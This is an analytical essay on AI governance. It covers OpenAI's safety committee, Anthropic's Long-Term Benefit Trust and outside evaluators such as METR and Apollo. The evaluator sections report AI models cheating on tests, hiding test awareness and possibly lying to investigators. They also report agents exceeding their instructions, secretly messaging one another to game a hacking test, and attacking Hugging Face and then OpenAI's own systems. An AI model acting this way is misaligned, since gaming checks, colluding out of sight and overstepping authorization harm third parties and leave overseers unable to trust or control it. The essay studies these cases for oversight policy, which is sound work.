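After the attack, OpenAI took several steps that one might expect an overseer to demand. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in training, which Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered. It began releasing Astra in September.

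Within weeks, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

| Decision in 2026 | Who publicly announced or explained it |
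|---|---|
| August: pause internal Astra work that missed stricter security rules | OpenAI, in a statement to Axios |
| August: pause training for two weeks | OpenAI |
| September: begin releasing GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| September: pause training of the most advanced models | OpenAI |
| September: hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, through its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain |

According to Jain's explanation of the last decision, engineers had tried to stop the model from giving up on difficult tasks, and it had improved. But it did not reliably stay within what users had authorized, or report accurately on its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on this trade-off, and Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Neither account mentions the committee.

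That is weak evidence that the committee played no part, because a company usually announces decisions in its own name, whichever body made them. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. As of early December 2026, there was no known public answer.

### Did the veto influence management?

The favorable interpretation is that OpenAI made these decisions in anticipation of a veto. A team preparing GPT-6.1 Astra would have known that four or five directors could examine its test results and halt the release, so it had reason to withdraw the model first.

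GPT-6.1 Astra fits this interpretation better than the pauses in training do. The model was finished and had a planned release, the situation in which the committee's power is clearest, and Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier. A manager who feared only that the committee would block a release could have kept training and added safeguards later, so the pauses are easier to explain as a response to the attack itself or to the fear of another one.

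The timing of the pauses is evidence against giving the committee most of the credit for them. It had been able to delay releases since September 2024, but the cluster of pauses came only after the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of September 2026, Bonta was also investigating OpenAI, and Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace for the whole industry. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Any of these could have made management more cautious, even if the committee was passive. But the models had also become more dangerous, so a committee that had found little to object to in 2024 might have found much more in 2026.

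OpenAI's decision to shelve a model like GPT-6.1 Astra may be only weak evidence that the committee is strict, because the attack and the investigations have already made management careful. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks the committee is equally likely to be strict or passive, and management would shelve such a model 80% of the time under a strict committee and 60% of the time under a passive one. Learning that OpenAI shelved the model should raise the observer's confidence in a strict committee from 50% to only 57%. In a year without such events, management might shelve the model just 20% of the time under a passive committee and still 80% of the time under a strict one, and the same news would raise the observer's confidence to 80%.

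The less favorable interpretation, which fits the same public facts, is that the committee follows management, approving releases or pauses according to what executives want. In September 2026 Altman was asking for restraint, so a committee that agreed with him and one that had overruled him would both have favored caution. A case in which executives wanted to release a model and the committee did not would help show which interpretation is right, but no such case is publicly known.

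Committee members could also have good reasons to allow a risky release. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies do little for society, because companies without them will take any profitable opportunity that the guarded ones give up. This lowers H in the earlier inequality. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model a month later, holding back OpenAI's model may prevent only a month of harm. Christiano accepts that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need national and international coordination, but thinks a single developer can still do a lot, partly by sharing evidence that others can check. The argument about rivals does not excuse weak containment, since a competitor's release would not have made OpenAI's own agents less likely to attack Hugging Face.

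On balance, the public evidence suggests that management stopped training and withheld a model mainly in response to events, though the committee's veto may have made management somewhat more willing to do so. The record does not establish that the committee defers, because outsiders do not know what it was told or what it asked for. The veto did not prevent the most serious known incident, which began at a stage that the power to block releases does not directly cover.

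It is also unknown whether a refusal would hold. Management would find it harder to override the committee than it was to reverse the 2023 dismissal, because two attorneys general could object. But Fried told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. A committee that expected this might use its veto only in the most serious cases, or avoid a refusal that would give investors a reason to demand the change.

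Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee that way. It could publish how many releases it reviewed each year, how many it delayed and what kinds of safeguards it required, perhaps some months later to protect commercial plans. The FDA has published refusal letters that contain far more sensitive detail.

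## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trustees who oversee Anthropic cannot order a halt to a release. The main power of their Long-Term Benefit Trust is to choose most of the company's directors, and the trustees must pursue any other aims through those directors. Anthropic described the Trust in 2023 as an experiment. That experiment now also involves public shareholders, because the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a record offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

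### What the Trust controls

The Trust holds one share of Class T stock, a special class with no claim on the company's profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, divides the votes among five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
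| F | Seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |

The Trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors who were willing to do it. To stop a model's release, the trustees would likewise have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who agreed, and the directors would then have to instruct management. The model could be on sale before they finished. Some board decisions also need more than a simple majority, according to Gioino, so even four votes may not be enough.

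Choosing directors is a reasonable way to influence a company over several years. Directors who know the trustees can remove them have a reason to take the mission seriously, and the trustees don't need to understand every product. Anthropic said at the outset that it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It wanted the trustees to focus on long-range problems, for example by making sure leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. But if the directors decline to delay a particular model, the trustees' only formal response is to remove them, a drastic sanction for a dispute about one launch.

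### Who the trustees are

Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. The company chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors. They must consult the directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new appointments and consider their views, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel. Amodei has no vote on who joins the Trust, but he can argue against a candidate before the trustees decide.

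A trustee should have little to lose by opposing management. She has no shares at stake and usually has a career elsewhere, so k in the earlier inequality is probably lower for her than it was for OpenAI's or Ben & Jerry's directors. But the short terms make her less secure against her fellow trustees, who can decline to re-elect her within a year.

The first five trustees included Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and both seats were still empty at the end of May 2024. In January 2026, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who were also original trustees, finished their terms, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined (Anthropic, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs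 the Trust, was then the only original trustee left.

The current membership should be clearer for a body with this much power. A count from the months before the stock market listing includes three trustees: Shah, Richard Fontaine (a national security expert) and Ben Bernanke (a former chair of the Federal Reserve). It omits Cuéllar, so he may have left within months of joining, or the count may be wrong. If the count is right, two of the five seats are vacant.

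None of those three is known for technical work on AI safety. The commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with this experience may be good at judging a chief executive or foreseeing economic disruption, but they would need help to tell whether a model's test results were alarming.

### The directors the Trust has elected

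| Director | Known for | Joined | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Running the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Left in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founding Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Serving in the Trump White House | February 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Running the drugmaker Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

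Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If the trustees have any influence over a particular release, it is most likely through these two members.

The Trust was slow to use its power of appointment. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, reaching a majority within four years at the latest. Under a timetable Anthropic described in 2024, the Trust would have the right to elect a majority that November. But the company did not announce a majority of Trust appointees until Narasimhan joined in April 2026, about 17 months later. The majority lasted just over five weeks, until Kreps left.

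His departure left the board evenly split between directors elected by the Trust and directors elected by stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, found the seat still vacant on October 7, with three directors in each group. The stockholders had elected Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks ties, so the Trust's appointees could not have outvoted the other three on anything, even if they had all agreed. The certificate was due to change again before the listing, so the tiebreak may have changed too.

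An unused appointment is easier to interpret than an unused veto, because filling an empty seat would not threaten anyone's job or delay a product. Overseers elsewhere often defer because acting would be so disruptive, but that explains little here. Suitable candidates may be hard to find, and a part-time Trust with vacancies of its own may work slowly. Whatever the reason, the trustees left Amodei with a deciding vote that they could have taken away by naming a director.

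The makeup of the board's nominating committee is a better guide to executive influence at Anthropic than the share of co-opted directors, the measure Coles and colleagues used. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so every outside director counts as co-opted, whoever chose them. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill the nominating committee, but exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder controls the board. The Trust's board majority gives Anthropic this status, The Standard reports, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trustees still elect their four directors, but an executive now has a formal role in nominations to the board that is supposed to supervise her.

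### What the trustees can find out

Class T stock entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. This notice gives the trustees time to object to the actions but no right to block them. Morley and colleagues also describe a separate agreement that lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may withhold some material, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

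A right to ask for information helps trustees only if they know what to ask for. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy partly addressed this by promising the board and the Trust the results of dangerous-capability tests and a quarterly report on how well the company was following the policy. Anthropic's staff prepare that information, so the trustees still depend on the organization they oversee unless they commission work of their own.

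The law gives the public no obvious way to make the trustees act. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the Trust in court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Both can sue if the trustees neglect investors. As at Ben & Jerry's, the people the mission is meant to protect may have nobody who can sue on their behalf.

### Changing the Trust without the trustees

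The trustees and stockholders can amend the arrangement by agreement. Until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also amend it by agreement with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without any trustee's consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

The company has never announced the thresholds, saying only that they rise as the Trust's power grows. The older certificate of incorporation gave some figures. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a weak source because its checks are automated, puts the requirement at 75% of the voting power at first and 85% later. One of its entries dates the change to November 2024 and another to November 2025. Votes of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, the kind startup investors usually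 hold, offered an alternative route. The 75% excluded non-voting preferred stock, so some large investors would have had no say.

By October 2026 the certificate had changed, and loops found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Its procedure for converting the Class T share required the Trust's consent. The author presumed that the override was now in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

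Then the stock market filing shifted power towards the founders. On thezvi's reading, the co-founders' Class F share and the employees' votes are together enough to overrule the Trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. Dario and Daniela Amodei are two of the seven.

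Public investors together have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they could not end the Trust by themselves under any rule that counts all those votes. If the old 85% threshold applied to those votes, for example, ending the Trust would require the founders' 50.1% and about 70% of the remaining votes. No public source confirms that the company would count the votes this way.

The kill switch that Fried and Reiter analyzed belonged to investors who might lose money. If thezvi is right, these changes give a version of it to management and staff. Anthropic's employees could then join the founders in voting to overrule the trustees, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's employees did.

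The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their share and the employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would then face no dominant stockholder, so it may be a much stronger check on the founders' successors than on the founders.

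### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics have argued since 2024 that the trust might be powerless. They reason that if stockholders can remove the trustees' powers, the trustees may avoid doing anything that stockholders strongly dislike, even if no vote is ever held. Outsiders could not tell how serious this threat was, because Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the percentages of stockholder votes needed to remove those powers. The critics also took the secrecy as a sign that the percentages would look bad, since publishing them would otherwise do the company little harm.

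The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Companies often keep agreements with investors private for reasons unrelated to weakness, and at least one critic tentatively judged the threshold reasonable after studying the certificate. The request to publish the agreement still seems fair, because Anthropic cites the Trust as a reason to believe that it will put its mission ahead of profit, and outsiders can't assess that claim without knowing who can abolish the Trust.

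Anthropic defends the override by arguing that a new kind of institution is unlikely to be right at the first attempt. It wanted the Trust to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but it also wanted a way out if the design failed, so it compromised by raising the threshold over time. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders against the trustees' mistakes, and the Ben & Jerry's case shows that investors have some reason to want this protection.

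Fried thinks the kill switch makes the arrangement workable. If investors strongly object to a plan, he told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off". He thinks the guardians can still push the company in a certain direction, provided they don't go too far.

A hypothetical example shows how much power that could leave the Trust. Suppose each month of delay to a product harms stockholders by 1 unit, and overruling the Trust would harm them by 6 units through effort, publicity and lost trust. They will accept up to six months of delay. Trustees who want a four-month delay can get it, and trustees who want twelve months will settle for six. Stockholders don't use the override in either case, and it limits the delay only in the second.

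Now suppose that the founders and staff would lose only 2 by overruling the Trust, since they are few and already work together. If they also lose 1 for each month of delay, the limit falls to two months. But the founders say they care about safety, so a month's delay may bother them less than it would an ordinary investor. If they lose 0.25 a month, they would tolerate eight months. Concentrating votes in their hands could therefore give the trustees more or less room to delay, depending on what the founders want.

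Fried's argument is convincing for moderate disagreements but much less so for the extreme events for which Anthropic says it created the Trust, since those are likely to require the longest and most expensive delays. Fried calls the arrangement untested and would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years.

A long delay is also becoming more expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering. The company could cover a year of those payments without selling anything, but it could not also cover its other costs for long. It would survive a pause of a few months, though at great expense, but might not survive one of several years. Directors considering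 a pause that long will know that the company has already committed to these payments.

### The dropped promise to pause

The best available test of the Trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of more capable models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

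The Trust exists for decisions like this. The decision concerned catastrophic risk, involved a conflict between a safety promise and the company's competitive position, and was important enough for the trustees to want a say. The trustees had elected three of the six directors then in office, although Liddell had joined only 11 days before the new policy took effect. Two long-serving trustees had left the previous month.

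No public record shows whether the trustees or their appointees asked for the change, accepted it, won concessions or opposed it and lost. The company probably consulted them on a decision of this size, but their advice is unknown. The revision shows only that the Trust did not stop the company from dropping the pledge.

The trustees may well have agreed with the change. The argument that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, and someone who cared only about safety could accept it. The trustees might also learn more from the regular risk reports than from a pledge the company had never had to carry out. If these reasons persuaded them, they did not defer to the company.

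Trustees who disagreed had few good options. They could not reject a single policy, so they would have had to remove directors they had recently chosen, or elect another and hope to win a later vote. Dissenting in public would have been easier. Even one trustee's statement would have shown outsiders that the safeguard was under strain, much as Christiano's statement did at OpenAI.

The revision also makes the trustees' job harder. Under the earlier pledge to pause, they could ask whether the safeguards were adequate and, if not, hold the company to that pledge. Under the new policy they must also judge how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is, and management knows much more about that than they do.

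On the day of the stock market listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He said it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi reads the registration statement as more guarded, with Anthropic bringing in outside evaluators on its own but slowing development only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei's promise sets no threshold or deadline, so a trustee who thought he had broken it would have only her own judgment to rely on in disputing his.

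## Outside evaluators of AI models

A trustee could better judge whether Amodei had kept his promise with a report from someone who had studied Anthropic's models and did not work for him. A few organizations produce such reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete alone, and studies whether they could escape human control. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation.

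### Testing without a power to refuse

Before a release, an evaluator usually gets temporary access to the model, runs its own tests, tells the developer what it found and often publishes a summary. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported such work since the launch of GPT-4. Evaluators also investigate accidents and check developers' own safety reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

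Outside evaluators such as METR can advise a developer or warn the public, but they can't block a release. METR (2026) told readers not to treat its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight or accountability". In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that federal officials evaluate the most capable models before release but not decide whether companies may release them (CSO Online, 2026).

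An evaluator can therefore change the overseer's estimate of how likely the danger is to be real (p in the earlier inequality), but someone else has to act on that estimate. At OpenAI, that is management or the directors on its Safety and Security Committee.

### What evaluators need from developers

Evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model. When METR, then part of a group called ARC, tested GPT-4, it said a reliable judgment would require access to the final model and the chance to train it further. METR also acknowledged that its early evaluations were informal pilots, for which developers had given it computing credits.

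Access has improved since then. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that access to the final version comes too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

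Outside evaluators have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days with a model before its release. An evaluator with only a few days can run its standard tests but has little chance to design new ones or repeat a surprising result.

METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, and it can afford this policy. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It does accept free use of the developers' models, and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits in six days.

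Confidentiality terms give developers further control. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. Both understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and METR said it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. An informal understanding is least reliable when a conclusion would be very damaging, and nobody has yet tested this one with a finding that would stop a launch.

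### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, with length defined by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

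| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may make the figure too low. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

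Suppose a safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours (an invented threshold). The first method would put GPT-5.6 Sol clearly below 50 hours, and the last would put it far above. The second would also put it above, but with an interval so wide that the true figure could easily be below. If the evaluator can't say which figure is right, the developer's view is likely to prevail, because the developer makes the decision.

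METR still reached several conclusions about the model. The table separates its own measurements from what it learned from OpenAI.

| METR's conclusion | Its own evidence | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model often cheats | Cheating in METR's tests | Reports of internal incidents |
| Its abilities are not far beyond other leading models | The long-term trend, but no robust measurement | Scores on other benchmarks |
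| It could not fully automate AI research, and is below OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement | Mostly follows from the previous conclusion | The same scores, and OpenAI's definition of the level |
| OpenAI's ability to catch severe misbehavior is reassuring | The model misbehaved fairly openly | Incidents OpenAI had detected and shared |

The conclusion about cheating is the best supported, because METR saw the cheating. The two conclusions about ability may well be right, since outsiders can compare OpenAI's scores with their own once a model is public. But if OpenAI had sent METR only its less impressive scores, METR would have had no measurement precise enough to contradict them.

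The weakest reassurance is the one about OpenAI's monitoring. METR reasoned that a company that detects and reports cheating would probably notice something worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this argument took up much of a brief summary. It also reports that, in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than the previous model that it was being tested. The model may have become worse at recognizing tests, or may have recognized them without saying so.

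About two weeks after METR's post, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and another OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. METR had not ruled this out, and had warned that ordinary pre-release testing could not reveal whether models were learning to evade monitoring. But a list of the incidents the developer caught does not show how many it missed.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

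OpenAI gave outsiders much wider access after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work inside the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract. OpenAI at first allowed them two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and shared a broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

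The investigators could check whether this evidence was complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the transcripts of the agents responsible. They estimated from this that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together mostly on ways to cheat on a hacking test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. No outsider could have established this from OpenAI's public statements.

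The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In this case, investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and the inquiry did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

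The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, or the agents' later break-in to the company's systems. It therefore explains what the agents did much better than why the company failed to stop them, and a safety committee would need to understand both.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the public report noted it.

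Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about wanting to keep developers' goodwill. They wrote that METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next accident. These concerns affected some of their choices in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

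An evaluator can feel this pressure without caring about money or status. Suppose a blunt report would do 10 units more good than a mild one, but carries a 30% chance that the developer excludes the evaluator from its next four models. If each of those assessments would also do 10 units of good, the blunt report gains 10 units but loses 12 on average, so an evaluator who cares only about safety would choose the mild report. The blunt report would be worthwhile only if the chance of exclusion were below 25%, and a developer can keep the chance above that level without making a threat.

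### The expertise gap

METR's researchers are skilled, but they know less about a particular model than the people who trained it. The right instructions and software can greatly improve a model's performance, so an outsider who gets a low score may not know whether the model is weak or the setup was poor. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the software that runs its coding agents. The guide should have made the tests more accurate, but it also meant that METR relied on OpenAI for advice on how to test OpenAI's product.

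The volume of evidence is a problem for everyone. The Hugging Face transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If each of the 1,300 transcripts had just 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators had six days, so they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents.

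The investigators' agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They tried to check its work by hand, but often found the transcripts and the analysis hard to understand. Greenblatt said afterwards that he lacked "good approaches" for understanding what many AI systems are doing when they work together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

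OpenAI's staff presumably face much the same difficulty. The expertise gap therefore differs from the one in drug regulation, where the agency's statisticians can rerun a company's analysis with well-established methods. Giving an AI evaluator all the developer's data would narrow the gap between evaluator and developer, but both might still misunderstand the model.

There are also few people to do the work. Evaluators compete for staff with companies that can pay in valuable shares, and occasionally a developer may try to buy the whole organization. The Information reported that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an assessor. Mowshowitz cites the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog, thezvi, and says that Goodfire turned the offer down. In such a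 small field, many of the qualified people have worked for a developer or might want to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address part of this problem.

A government could hire evaluators itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry, because there are only about five leading developers. The government would still have to recruit from the same small group of people.

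### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators were supposed to have access much like an employee's, so they could study models during training and internal use instead of waiting for a finished product.

The first serious dispute was about publication. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same week, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. A day later Anthropic announced terms that met much of this proposal, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

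Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table compares three of the arrangements.

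| Evaluator | Staff and time | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic encourages it | No approval needed; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Approved employees; OpenAI must know about others | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
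| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Approved researchers | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI concedes that this study is narrower than the one METR proposed. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

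Limits on contact with staff may matter most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boeing's delegated engineers also had to raise problems inside the company before the regulator could hear of them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

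OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information. Either way, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be cautious about telling outside evaluators about a worrying test result.

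OpenAI told critics that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It calls the program a first phase, and short pilots are a sensible way to find out which kinds of access cause problems. OpenAI was not required to let any assessors in. Mother Jones, one of the harsher critics, discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI.

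### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

If either company dislikes an evaluator, it can let the work end rather than dismiss the evaluator. Transluce intends to follow its six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be hoping for better access from the company it is assessing while it writes its first report.

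Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR takes none from developers. Anthropic, however, will pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the things evaluators need. The company accepts that a shared fund or a government should pay, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet.

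METR and Transluce refuse payment from developers, but this solves only part of the problem. The researchers in Gujarat also stopped factories from choosing their own auditors and re-checked the auditors' readings. AI developers still choose their evaluators, and few outsiders have the access to repeat an evaluator's work.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change this. CNBC reports that Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord is voluntary and doesn't specify who would pay, what access evaluators would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI can therefore present its pilots as supporting the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, even though the pilots fall short of Altman's own pledge.

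State measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry raise the same questions. Legally requiring an audit would prevent a developer from skipping it, but the developer might still choose and pay the auditor. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient one on the list. Assigning auditors at random would help more, but there are so few qualified groups that each might review the same developer repeatedly.

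### Influence without a veto

Evaluators can still affect what developers do, because publication makes some kinds of behavior embarrassing. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so refusing can embarrass OpenAI even though it has the right to refuse. Publicity may also have moved Anthropic towards METR's position on publication. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations, though this doesn't show that publicity was the reason.

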